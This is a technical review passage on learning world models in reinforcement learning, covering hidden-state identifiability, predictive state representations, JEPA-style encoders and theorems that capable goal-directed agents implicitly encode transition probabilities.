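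They also propose a rule for when to act on a model's prediction. The agent changes its planned action only if the predicted gain exceeds a bound on the model's error for that comparison. In simulated environments, this reduced the share of harmful changes from 5.1% to 0.3%. They then tried the rule on language-model agents that call software tools, with a second language model predicting the results of each call. An agent based on Llama-3.1-8B completed 63% of tasks on its own and 51% when it always followed the predictions. It completed 92% when it followed only the predictions that passed the check.

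## Recovering hidden states and dynamics from observations

Most of the results so far concern agents that see the true state of their environment. An agent with a camera or a few sensors has to infer the state as well as learn how it changes. Its model can then be accurate only up to a relabelling of the states. Very different sets of states can also produce exactly the same observations.

### One state or two

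Suppose someone claims that the factory machine has two working states, W1 and W2, which look the same to the agent, earn the same rewards and break down with the same probabilities. In one model, every repair and every successful run leads to W1. In another, each leads to W1 or W2 with equal probability. In a third, repairs lead to W1 and the machine then alternates between the two states until it breaks down.

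All three models assign the same probability to every sequence of observations and rewards, whatever the agent does. Researchers call such models observationally equivalent, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Yet the first and third models' distributions over where a slow run from W1 leads do not overlap (their total variation distance is 1). Asking which model is right makes sense only if the question is limited to something the agent could observe.

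One solution is to prefer the model with the fewest states, which eliminates W2. Another is to drop hidden states and keep only predictions the agent could test.

### Predictive state representations

The standard model of an environment with hidden states is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The state changes as in an MDP, but the agent sees only an observation, whose probability depends on the state, so the best action may depend on the whole history of observations and actions. An agent that knows the POMDP can summarise this history in a belief state, which lists the probability of each hidden state.

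*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) proposed an alternative without hidden states. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "reset, then see a 1". The prediction for a test is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation (PSR) is a set of tests whose predictions are enough to calculate the prediction for every other test.

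Their example has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one position left or right at random, or leaves it in place if it would go past the end. "Reset" sends it to the far right. The agent sees a 1 if it resets when the system is already there, and a 0 otherwise. Just after a reset, a second reset is certain to show a 1. After one or two floats the probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it continues to fall towards 0.2. An agent that remembers only its last ten steps can't always predict this correctly, because the last reset may have been longer ago. A predictive state representation (PSR) can, by tracking the probability of seeing a 1 in five tests, which are resetting now or after one, two, three or four floats. When the agent floats, the prediction for "after one float" becomes the prediction for "now", and so on. The new prediction for "after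 four floats" is a weighted sum of the old predictions.

Littman and colleagues prove that if a finite-state POMDP describes an environment, a PSR needs no more tests than the smallest such POMDP has states. Three years later, Singh, James and Rudary gave a more general account in *Predictive State Representations*. They imagine an infinite table with a row for every history, a column for every test, and the probability of the test after that history in each cell. The table contains everything anyone could learn about the environment by acting in it. Its rank is the number of tests whose probabilities are needed to calculate all the others as weighted sums. Splitting the working state in two adds a hidden state but changes no cell, so the rank stays the same.

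PSRs are more general than POMDPs with finitely many states, because some environments that no such POMDP can describe have a table of rank 3. PSRs can also be much smaller if their calculations aren't limited to weighted sums. Singh and colleagues describe a ring of k bits that the agent can rotate, seeing only one bit at a time. With 20 bits, a POMDP needs about a million states and a linear PSR needs about a million tests, but a nonlinear PSR needs only 21 tests.

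### When learning is feasible

Even when a finite PSR exists, learning it may take far too long. Suppose a lock has ten buttons and opens only after the right sequence of six presses. One wrong press puts the lock in a bad state for the rest of the attempt, but the agent can't tell until the end, so it has to try the million possible codes one by one. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, use such a lock to illustrate why the number of samples needed to learn a POMDP can grow exponentially with episode length.

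They then identify a large class of POMDPs that are easier. The requirement, as worded in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022), is that no two different mixtures of hidden states generate the same distribution of observations. Consider a matrix in which each column lists the observation probabilities for one hidden state. Its smallest singular value measures how well the environment meets the requirement, and the environment is α-weakly revealing if this value is at least α. If the lock had a light that was red with probability 0.6 in the good state and 0.4 in the bad one, the value would be 0.2. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 it would be 0.02, and if the light didn't depend on the state it would be 0.

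Liu and colleagues prove that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy from a number of samples polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the episode length and 1/α. Some dependence on 1/α is unavoidable. Their algorithm also uses optimism. It keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one does, picks the one that allows the highest expected reward, and follows the optimal policy for that model.

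An environment with more hidden states than possible observations always fails this test. The warning lamp lights for both jams and leaks, but a few more steps might separate them if the two faults respond differently to some action. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the condition to the next m observations. The number of samples then grows with Aᵐ, where A is the number of actions, and they show that at least Aᵐ⁻¹ samples can be necessary.

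Being able to check the state also helps. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies agents that can take an action to measure the state, and proves that having this action guarantees a strong form of the two-step condition. An agent that could inspect the lock after every press would find the code one button at a time, in at most 60 attempts.

These theorems guarantee a good policy, but the agent may still not learn the hidden states. Suppose a fair coin toss picks one of two hidden states at every step. A light that is red with probability 0.6 in one state and 0.4 in the other is red half the time overall, independently at each step. The same is true of a light with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Both models are weakly revealing, but they are observationally equivalent. The agent loses no reward by confusing them, since Liu and colleagues assume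 that rewards depend only on observations. The best policy is also hard to compute. Even for a known POMDP, finding it is PSPACE-complete, so there is probably no fast general method. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues isn't practical for large problems.

### Why images do not determine latent variables

The problem remains even when every image contains the full state. Suppose a robot arm has two joint angles, z = (z₁, z₂), and a camera turns them into an image x = g(z). The function g is unknown but invertible, so no two positions of the arm look the same. Even a large collection of these images doesn't determine the angles.

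*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives an example with two independent standard Gaussian variables, z₁ and z₂. The example rotates every point (z₁, z₂) about the origin by an angle of π times its distance from the origin. This sends (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and (1.5, 0) to (0, −1.5), and leaves (2, 0) where it was. The Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction and the twist doesn't change any point's distance from the origin, so the twisted variables have exactly the same distribution as the true ones. They can also produce the same images, by undoing the twist and then applying g, the function that turns the true variables into images. A learner therefore can't tell from unordered images alone which variables are the true ones, but a planner that used the twisted ones would represent a straight movement as a spiral.

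Klindt and colleagues review several kinds of extra structure that can distinguish the true variables from the twisted ones. Observations over time help if the angles change gradually, because the true variables are then easier to predict from one image to the next than the twisted ones, which swing round the origin whenever the distance changes. Interventions also help, because moving one joint while the other stays still shows which features of the image depend on that joint. Similarly, an agent that knows its own actions can look for the parts of the image that respond to them.

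### Recovering only what the agent controls

An agent may not need all the latent variables. A model of a robot arm, for example, can leave out a television in the background. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, give the analogy of the video game *Link's Awakening*. The 2019 version played much like the 1993 original but took up 5.8 gigabytes instead of 8 megabytes, mostly because of the graphics.

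AC-State divides the hidden state into a controllable part s, which the agent's actions change, and an outside part e, which evolves by itself and never affects s. It trains an encoder that maps each image to one of a limited number of codes. The codes of two images k steps apart are used to predict the first action the agent took between them. Among the encoders that predict this action as well as possible, AC-State selects the one with the fewest codes. A television in the background doesn't help predict the action as long as the agent doesn't choose its actions by what is on the screen, so the encoder drops it. Counting transitions between codes then gives a model of the controllable part.

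An encoder trained to predict actions from consecutive images can miss differences between states that it would learn by predicting over several steps. Suppose that going left leads through state L to L2 and going right leads through R to R2, with no further choices on the way. To predict the action from consecutive images, the encoder must distinguish L from R but not L2 from R2, because the action just before L2 or R2 makes no difference. To predict the first action from images two steps apart, it must also distinguish L2 from R2, because that action determines which of them the agent reaches.

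Lamb and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with nine positions. AC-State recovered all nine despite changing distractions. A one-step version merged three positions, and an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct images, merged positions that looked alike.

However, the proof contained a mistake. Lamb and colleagues believed that looking ahead D steps was enough, where D is the largest number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) gives a counterexample with four states. From state a, one action leads through b and c back to a, and the other leads through d back to a, so D is 3. Within three steps of a, the agent can reach c only in two steps, and d only in one or three. AC-State receives the number of steps as an input, so it can predict the action just as well with c and d merged. After four steps,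 the agent can be in either state, depending on its actions, but the merged model doesn't distinguish them.

Levine and colleagues prove that 2D² + D steps are always enough unless the environment is periodic, meaning that the agent can return to a state only after multiples of some fixed number of steps. In that case, there may be no number of steps that is enough. Their corrected method also trains the encoder to make the next code predictable from the current code and action, and they prove that the method works for periodic environments too.

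The guarantee still requires that the controllable part be finite and deterministic, that the agent be able to get from any state to any other, and that each image reveal the state. The factory machine isn't deterministic, since its breakdowns are random. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (2024) relaxes the last requirement to allow for a "noisy TV", a source of noise that the agent can bring into view or hide. *CF-JEPA* (2026), which also separates controllable from uncontrollable latent variables, handles irrelevant backgrounds but not objects that block the view of the task. There is also evidence that the theory doesn't carry over to trained networks. The methods in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) used multi-step prediction of actions and did not learn the minimal state.

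Even a perfectly learned controllable state could omit something important. A driver can't control a traffic light, and the light doesn't change how the car responds to the steering wheel, so the controllable state excludes it. Lamb and colleagues note that this state is sufficient for optimal behaviour only if the reward doesn't depend on what it excludes.

### Recovering latent states up to rotation

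AC-State applies to a finite set of states. For continuous variables such as joint angles, the main 2026 result concerns LeJEPA, a method for training image encoders. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design that compares or predicts codes instead of reconstructing pixels. LeJEPA trains the encoder to give related images, such as nearby video frames, similar codes. Giving every image the same code would satisfy this goal, so LeJEPA also pushes the overall distribution of codes towards a standard Gaussian.

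Klindt and colleagues assume that the true latent variables are independent standard Gaussians and that each changes between images according to

z′ = ρz + √(1−ρ²)·η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the old and new values. Let h(z) be the code that the encoder produces when the latent state is z. They prove that the training loss is lowest exactly when h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The encoder then recovers the true variables apart from the choice of axes. No method of this kind could fix the axes, because a standard Gaussian has no preferred direction.

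The proof uses Hermite polynomials to split any function of a Gaussian variable into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree parts. A part of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ between one image and the next. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic and 0.73 for the cubic. Any nonlinearity therefore makes consecutive codes less alike, so the best encoder has none. This is why the twisted variables fail even though their distribution is perfect.

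A second theorem proves the converse, that among worlds with independent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, only Gaussian latent variables guarantee linear recovery. With other latent variables, the most predictable feature of a variable is a nonlinearly stretched version of it.

The theory also bounds the error of encoders that fall slightly short of the optimum. If the loss is δ above its minimum and the codes have exactly the right variances and covariances, the mean squared error is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1−ρ)). For δ = 0.01, this is about 0.06 when ρ = 0.9 but 0.76 when ρ = 0.99. The bound is weak when ρ is close to 1 because consecutive images then hardly differ, so even a badly distorted encoder comes close to the minimum loss.

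### The Reacher test

Klindt and colleagues tried the method on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. In one version, they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process that the theorem assumes. In the other, the images came from 10,000 episodes of a policy that moved the arm towards goals. They then measured R², the share of the variance in the codes that a linear function of the joint angles could explain.

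| Data | R² of the codes, given the joint angles |
|---|---|
| Broad sampling, ρ = 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Broad sampling, ρ = 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Goal-directed policy, images 1 frame apart | −0.39 |
| Goal-directed policy, images 8 frames apart | 0.50 |

The negative value means that the linear function did worse than a constant would have. The encoder trained on goal-directed data never scored above 0.50 at any frame separation. The arm, the camera and the training method were the same, so the difference came from the data. The data also affected planning. When the researchers drew a straight line between two codes and looked up the arm positions along it, the encoder trained on broad data gave paths about as short as the ideal ones, while the encoder trained on goal-directed data gave longer paths.

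The failure was only partial, since a linear function of the codes still recovered about 80% of the variance in each joint angle when the images were 8 frames apart. The test also doesn't isolate the cause, because the goal-directed data violated several of the theorem's assumptions at once. The angles weren't Gaussian, one joint moved more predictably than the other, and the angles wrapped round at their limits. In the successful version, the researchers chose the joint angles directly instead of having an agent produce them. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions, but an agent that is good at its task will usually behave differently.

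### Adding actions

The LeJEPA theorem covers how latent variables change but not how they respond to actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend it to an encoder h trained together with a predictor F, which takes a code and an action and predicts the next code. They make three assumptions:

1. The latent state z has a standard Gaussian distribution, z and the action a are jointly Gaussian under the behaviour policy, and an invertible function g turns z into the observation x.
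2. The next state is z′ = Az + Ba + ξ, where A and B are fixed matrices and ξ is independent Gaussian noise, and z′ has the same distribution as z.
3. F is continuous, and flexible enough to make the best possible prediction for any encoder.

Training minimises the average of ‖h(x′) − F(h(x), a)‖², with the codes restricted to a standard Gaussian distribution. Whether this recovers the truth depends on two quantities. Let R be the covariance matrix of Az + Ba, the predictable part of the next state. Then

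representation margin = λ_min(R) − λ_max(R)²,

transition margin = λ_min(E[Cov(a|z)]),

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The transition margin measures how much the action still varies once the state is fixed, in the direction where it varies least.

Theorem 1 states that if both margins are positive, every encoder and predictor that minimise the loss satisfy

h(g(z)) = Qz and F(Qz, a) = Q(Az + Ba)

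for some rotation or reflection Q. The second equation holds for every state and action, including those that the behaviour policy rarely produces.

The proof extends the Hermite argument. The codes have a fixed variance, so minimising the prediction error means choosing the codes whose next values are most predictable. Each latent variable has variance 1, and the eigenvalues of R give the share of variance that is predictable in different directions. This share is at least λ_min for linear features and at most λ_max² for features of degree two or higher. If λ_min > λ_max², every linear feature is more predictable than every nonlinear one, so the best encoder is linear. The Gaussian restriction on the codes then forces the encoder to be a rotation or reflection.

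Suppose the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.7. In the less predictable direction, 70% of the variance is predictable, compared with at most 0.8² = 64% for a nonlinear feature. The margin is 0.7 − 0.64 = 0.06, so the theorem guarantees recovery. If the eigenvalues are instead 0.9 and 0.5, the square of the first variable is 81% predictable and the second variable only 50%, so the margin is 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31. An encoder might then do better by coding the first variable twice, once directly and once through a nonlinear feature, and ignoring the second. It can therefore leave out a noisy variable even if that variable matters more to the agent than the predictable one.

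A negative margin removes the guarantee but doesn't prove failure, because the distorted code would also have to meet the Gaussian restriction. In experiments with two latent variables, Zhang and colleagues kept one eigenvalue at 0.6 and raised the other from 0.1 to 0.6. The margin turns positive at 0.36, but the errors fell smoothly, with no jump at that point. (In the world that Klindt and colleagues study, all variables are equally predictable, so this margin is always positive.)

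### Zero training error and wrong action effects

The transition margin is zero if the policy always takes the same action in a given state. This is the same closed-loop identification problem as with the furnace. Even with a perfect encoder, the data determine only the combined effect of state and action. Suppose z′ = 0.5z + 0.4a + noise and the policy is a = z. Two wrong models fit the data as well as the true model: z′ = 0.9z, in which actions do nothing, and z′ = 1.3z − 0.4a, in which they have the opposite effect. If the agent tries a = −1 when z = 1, the true average next state is 0.1, but these models predict 0.9 and 1.7.

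Random variation in the actions fixes this in principle. If the policy adds independent noise of standard deviation σ to each component of the action, the transition margin is σ², and any σ above zero is enough for Theorem 1, but a small σ leaves the effects of actions poorly determined. Zhang and colleagues construct predictors whose excess error is δ on the policy's own actions and δ/σ² on actions with a standard deviation of 1 around the same averages. In the example with σ = 0.1, a model that adds 0.3(a − z) to the correct prediction has an excess error of 0.0009 on the policy's own actions and 0.09 on the wider range. A network whose training stops slightly too early could make such an error, though the theorem doesn't show that it usually would.

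The researchers trained networks on 100,000 transitions for each of several levels of noise in the training actions. Without noise, the networks' predictions were accurate for the policy's own actions but poor for other actions. The researchers then had a planner choose among 210 six-step plans by comparing the predicted end state with a goal. The chosen plans often ended far from the goal when there was little noise in training, but this error almost disappeared when there was a lot.

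### How far these settings are from real agents

The assumptions exclude much of what agents face. A single image of a moving arm doesn't show its speed, and objects can block each other from view, so g is often not invertible. A robot's foot hitting the ground doesn't obey a linear equation. The distribution of states also changes as an agent improves its policy, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume that it stays the same. Their theorem recovers only the average next state. After a fast run of the factory machine, that average would be a blend of working, jammed and leaking that doesn't match any actual state of the machine.

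Some of the assumptions may be less restrictive than they look. Klindt and colleagues argue that the variables relevant to a task are often roughly Gaussian because they combine many small influences, though they admit that this argument isn't evidence. They also tested encoders with the wrong number of dimensions. An encoder with fewer dimensions than there were latent variables recovered as many variables as it had dimensions and lost the rest, instead of recovering all of them less accurately.

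Both theorems also assume unlimited data and a network whose loss is at or near the lowest possible value. They show that accurate models can be learned from images in at least one kind of world, but the experiments with goal-directed and noise-free policies show that an agent's own behaviour can easily prevent this. Whether trained agents have such models has to be tested empirically, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider do so for several current systems in environments where the true state is known.

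### Recovering only what the task needs

Another line of work drops the linear and Gaussian assumptions but has a narrower goal. In *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) try to recover only the latent variables that matter for a given task. For example, a self-driving car needs the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, but not their colours.

They assume that an unknown invertible function turns latent variables into observations and that the data include task labels. They first determine when each task is active. Two stretches of time share a task exactly when their states remain statistically dependent after conditioning on the task and on the states just before and after. Conditioning on these neighbouring states blocks any influence that passes from one moment to the next, so the remaining dependence must come from the shared task.

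The next step is to find the variables relevant to each task. Zheng and colleagues prove that a model trained only to fit the observations links each task to at least as many latent variables as are relevant, and may mix relevant variables with irrelevant ones. If training also requires the model to use no more links than the true process has, the variables it selects are an invertible function of the relevant ones alone. For the car, such a model might store position plus speed and position minus speed, and a planner could recover both position and speed from these, but the model could not store position plus colour. The proof also assumes that each variable's influence on the task varies enough between situations.

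In practice, nobody knows the true number of links, so the method includes a penalty that favours few links. On artificial data in which a fifth of the variables were relevant, the selected variables contained most of the information about the relevant ones and little about the others.

This selects different variables than AC-State does. In the model of Zheng and colleagues, latent variables affect a task through the agent's actions, so a traffic light counts as relevant if the driver responds to it, even though the driver can't control it. *CausalWAM* (2026) similarly defines a compact state as the variables that drive an agent's actions. Such a state can leave out ice on the road if the driver ignores it, even though ice changes the effect of braking.

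## Proofs that agents able to reach many goals encode their environment

The theorems in the previous section were about whether learners designed to build a model build an accurate one. Other theorems show what an agent must have learned, given what it can do, without assuming anything about how it learned or its internal structure.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest well-known claim of this kind is a theorem that Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that responds to a system's state with an action, and a good one keeps the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure unpredictability by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is certain and grows as probability spreads over more outcomes.

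Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem proves much less than its title implies. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that minimises entropy has a deterministic policy. Calling that policy, a list of states with their actions, a "model" is an interpretation.

Such a model may contain no information about the environment. Suppose that shutting a valve stops the water in a pipe whatever the pressure upstream. A regulator that keeps the valve shut makes the flow perfectly predictable and satisfies the theorem. But because its policy assigns the same action to every pressure, nobody could work out from the policy what the pressure is or what would happen if the valve opened.

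Richens and colleagues therefore require an estimate of the transition function with a known limit on its error, and don't accept a deterministic policy as evidence of a model. They get this estimate by considering agents with many goals instead of one.

### Goals and failure rates

The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other. The factory machine meets these conditions if both speed buttons start a repair when it is broken.

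A simple goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence that the agent must complete in order. A composite goal consists of one or more such sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. Its depth n is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

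Every goal has a maximum achievable probability of success. An agent has failure rate δ if its probability of success is at least 1−δ times that maximum on every goal of depth up to n. If the best strategy for the robot works 60% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.04 must succeed at least 57.6% of the time. The theorem also requires the agent's policy to be deterministic, but it assumes nothing about how the agent was trained or designed.

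Theorem 1 states that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P = P(s′|s,a), with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

### The proof as a series of bets

Suppose an outsider wants to know how often a fast run jams the factory machine. The true probability is 0.2. The outsider gives the agent a composite goal in which its first action is a bet on how many of 24 later fast runs will end in a jam. If the first action is a slow run, the agent succeeds if at most k of them do. If it is a fast run, the agent succeeds if more than k do. The agent must then make the 24 fast runs, repairing the machine whenever it breaks. Each of these runs adds two simple goals to the sequence, one for making the run and one for its outcome, and the first action adds another, so the depth is 49.

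Once the agent has placed its bet, it can't improve its chances. Every fast run has the same probability of a jam, and because the goal has no deadline, the agent can always get the machine working again for the next run. The binomial distribution therefore gives the best chance of winning each bet.

| k | Chance that at most k runs jam | Chance that more than k runs jam |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
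| 4 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

An optimal agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 4 and on "at most k" from k = 5. The outsider raises k until the agent's first action switches, then divides that k by the number of runs, which gives an estimate of 5/24, or 0.21.

An agent with failure rate δ may pick the worse bet, but only when that bet's chance of winning is at least 1−δ times the better bet's. With δ = 0.04, the agent always picks the better bet in the table, since even 0.46 is only 85% of 0.54. With δ = 0.5, the agent could choose wrongly at k = 4 or k = 5. The switch could then come at k = 4, 5 or 6, and the estimate could range from 0.17 to 0.25.

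To turn this into a general bound, let X be the number of jams in N runs and k* the value of k at the switch. The choices on either side of the switch imply that P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) are both at least (1−δ)/(2−δ). For an optimal agent (δ = 0) this is one half, so k* is a median of X. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the probability that X is t or more standard deviations from its mean on a given side is at most 1/(1+t²). Therefore k* is within 1/√(1−δ) standard deviations of the mean. The standard deviation of X is √(NP(1−P)), so dividing by N gives an error of at most √(P(1−P)/(N(1−δ))). Replacing N by (n−1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem.

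Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution, so its bound is loose for this one. For the jams, the bound on the error is 0.08 and the actual error is 0.008. Richens and colleagues use a sharper argument to show that the error shrinks like δ/√n + 1/n when δ is small and n is large.

### Common and rare transitions

With δ = 0.04 and n = 50, the bound allows an error of about 0.10 if P = 0.5. If P = 0.01, it allows an error of about 0.02, which is twice P. An estimate of zero is then within the bound, so the bound does not guarantee that the agent encodes the transition as possible.

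The reason is that a bet at depth 50 covers only 24 tries, and a transition with probability 0.01 fails to occur in any of them 79% of the time. The best bet is therefore "at most k" for every k, including zero, and an agent that thought the transition impossible would bet the same way. An optimal agent's choices don't reveal that the probability is above zero until there are 69 tries, at depth 139. Revealing a fault that occurs once in ten million runs would take about seven million tries.

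Small errors in single probabilities can also add up. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with probability 0.01. At depth 50, an optimal agent's bets give an estimate of zero for all 100 states, so the recovered model gives the action no possible outcome. Theorem 1 therefore comes close to guaranteeing accurate transition probabilities when each action has a few common outcomes, but can guarantee almost nothing when the probability is spread over many unlikely ones.

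When P is exactly 0 or 1, the bound is zero. One of the bets is then impossible to win, and no agent with δ below 1 chooses it. If the outsider knows that an environment isn't random, one try is enough to determine each transition, even with an agent that succeeds only one hundredth as often as it could.

Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 achieves only a tenth of the possible success rate, but if it does so for goals up to depth 501, its choices determine a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1.

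### Agents that look one step ahead

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound at n = 1, and Theorem 2 shows that no proof could give one. Theorem 2 concerns myopic agents, whose goals refer only to the next step, such as "be working at the next step". An optimal myopic agent takes the action most likely to lead directly to a goal state.

In the proof, Richens and colleagues consider environments in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is optimal there, whatever the transition probabilities are. Therefore, whatever choices a myopic agent makes, an outsider who sees them can't rule out any value between 0 and 1 for a given transition probability.

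An optimal myopic agent's choices do show how actions compare. If it runs the machine slow to keep it working, then slow running must be at least as likely as fast running to keep it working. The true probabilities, 1 and 0.75, fit this, but so do 0.3 and 0.2, so the choice doesn't determine the probabilities. The longer bets avoid this problem because they compare how often an outcome occurs with a known number, k out of N, instead of with the unknown effects of another action.

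### Random policies

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Theorem 1 to agents that choose at random. The extension requires δ below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin for every bet has a failure rate of at most one half, yet its choices contain no information about the environment. Its failure rate can't be higher because it wins half the time and the best agent wins at most every time.

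If δ is below one half, the agent must favour the better bet whenever that bet's chance of winning exceeds 1/2 + δ/(2(1−δ)), or 52% for δ = 0.04. The outsider looks for the k at which "at most k" becomes the more probable choice. This recovers the same transition probabilities as Theorem 1, but with a larger error. After N tries it is at most

√(2P(1−P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1−δ)/(1−2δ)).

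With 24 tries, δ = 0.04 and P = 0.5, this is 0.19, compared with 0.10 for a deterministic agent. As δ approaches one half, L grows without limit. An outsider who sees only the agent's actions, not the probabilities behind them, would also have to offer each bet many times.

### Hidden states

Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when the agent receives only observations, and that the recovered probabilities are the true probabilities of transitions between hidden states. This is surprising because observations don't determine those probabilities when, for example, two faults light the same warning lamp.

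The result depends on how the paper states goals, which refer to the hidden states themselves and have no deadline. An agent that presses buttons at random will eventually make all the required fast runs, and each run is as likely to jam as it would be for an agent that saw everything. Moving at random is therefore as good a way to carry out the bet as any other. The agent needs to know the probability of a jam only for its first action, and it can win the bet without ever learning that it won.

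The theorem doesn't imply that an agent could learn to bet this well. An agent that sees only the lamp would need luck, or feedback from someone who can see the hidden state, to bet correctly on jams. When observations don't determine the dynamics, the theorem's conclusion holds only for agents that couldn't have learned to bet this well from ordinary experience.

If the goals refer to observations instead, recovery can fail. Cifuentes gives an extreme case where all states look the same. The best policies there don't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover the probabilities from those policies. It is an open problem which transitions an outsider can recover in less extreme cases. The result also might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking a long time, because random movement would no longer be optimal.

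### Bets with only two alternatives

The goals in the original proof are cumbersome. Together, "at most k of 24" and "more than k of 24" list every possible order of outcomes, about 17 million sequences. Cifuentes shows that two sequences are enough when the agent is deterministic and sees the state.

The agent bets either that r fast runs will all jam or that m fast runs will all avoid a jam. The best chances of winning are Pʳ and (1−P)ᵐ, so an optimal agent's choice shows which is larger. If P = 0.2 and m = 24, the chance of avoiding a jam in all 24 runs is 0.0047. The agent would rather bet on three jams in three runs (0.008), but not on four in four (0.0016). These two choices imply that P is between 0.188 and 0.222.

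For optimal agents, this method's error shrinks on the order of log N / N, faster than the 1/√N in Theorem 1. The rate is the same for agents with δ below one half, though they need to handle goals about three times as deep. Cifuentes thinks the method probably works for larger δ too.

These goals are simple to state but hard to achieve. Near the switch, even the better bet wins less than 1% of the time, so checking that the agent has a low failure rate would take thousands of attempts. In the original proof, the better bet always wins at least half the time.

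### Guarantees for single transitions

Lu, Wu and colleagues object in *World Models in Pieces* (2026) that a real agent is good at some things and bad at others, as the big world hypothesis would suggest. A failure rate that holds for every goal then reflects only the agent's worst performance.

No suboptimal deterministic Markovian policy can keep its failure rate under a fixed bound below 1 at every goal depth. Suppose an agent achieves 95% of the best possible success rate on some goal. The proof uses a deeper goal that consists of achieving this one N times, returning to the starting state in between. The agent's relative success is then at most 0.95ᴺ, which is below one half after 14 repetitions.

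This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which fixes the depth in advance. It casts doubt on whether one can hold δ constant and increase n until the recovered model is as accurate as desired. But the proof assumes that the agent handles each repetition of a goal as it would handle that goal on its own, and an agent that takes goals as input might not. It also matters whether the agent is Markovian. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the goal always takes the same action in a given state while pursuing a given goal, so it is certain to fail some goals of depth 2 that an agent with memory can always achieve. An agent with memory could do slightly badly on one goal and perfectly on all the others, which would give it a uniform failure rate at every depth.

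Their positive result doesn't depend on this argument. It requires a low failure rate only on bets about the transition in question. The agent chooses between "exactly r of N tries" and "exactly r+1 of N tries". A short calculation shows that r is the likelier number when P is below (r+1)/(N+1), so an optimal agent's switch places P between two neighbouring fractions. For δ below one half, the error is at most

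1/(2(N+1)(1−2δ)) + δP(1−P)/(1−2δ).

With δ = 0.04, N = 50 and P = 0.5, this is about 0.02. It isn't directly comparable with the 0.10 from Theorem 1, because Lu and colleagues count tries, whereas Theorem 1 uses depth, and 50 tries need a depth of 101. The guarantees for the same numbers of tries are as follows.

| Guaranteed error for δ = 0.04, P = 0.5 | 24 tries (depth 49) | 50 tries (depth 101) |
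|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, deterministic agent | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Cifuentes, random agent | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Lu and colleagues, single transition | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The second term in the bound stays the same however many tries there are, so Theorem 1 gives the better guarantee beyond about 2,100 tries.

Lu and colleagues also provide an algorithm to certify the transitions to which their guarantee applies, but it needs the true transition probability P as an input, so it can't be used to discover an unknown probability. The algorithm uses the agent's bets to compute an interval that should contain P if the agent's failure rate is δ, and certifies the transition if P is inside it. Someone with a simulator or a good log of past data could still use it to audit an agent, by checking where the agent's choices match the environment.

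In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, 29% of the tested transitions passed at n = 100 and δ = 0.10, and 7% passed at δ = 0.01. The certified transitions necessarily had smaller errors than the rest, because the algorithm rejects transitions whose true probability lies outside the interval. A more informative test used a maze with 625 positions, where the agent planned with an incomplete model estimated from random walks. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when the researchers placed them at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

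### Encoding a model and using one

All of these theorems show that an outsider could calculate transition probabilities from an agent's choices, but not that the agent itself uses those probabilities. For example, someone could estimate the probability of a jam fairly well from a card that says "start fast for k up to 4 and slow from 5". An agent that only looked up such cards, with a set for every transition, would satisfy the premise of Theorem 1 without predicting or planning anything.

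Richens and colleagues accept this, writing that the theorem proves that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, and that the theorem supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The conference version has a different title, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). "Contain" describes the theorem more accurately than "need", which suggests that the agent relies on the model to act.

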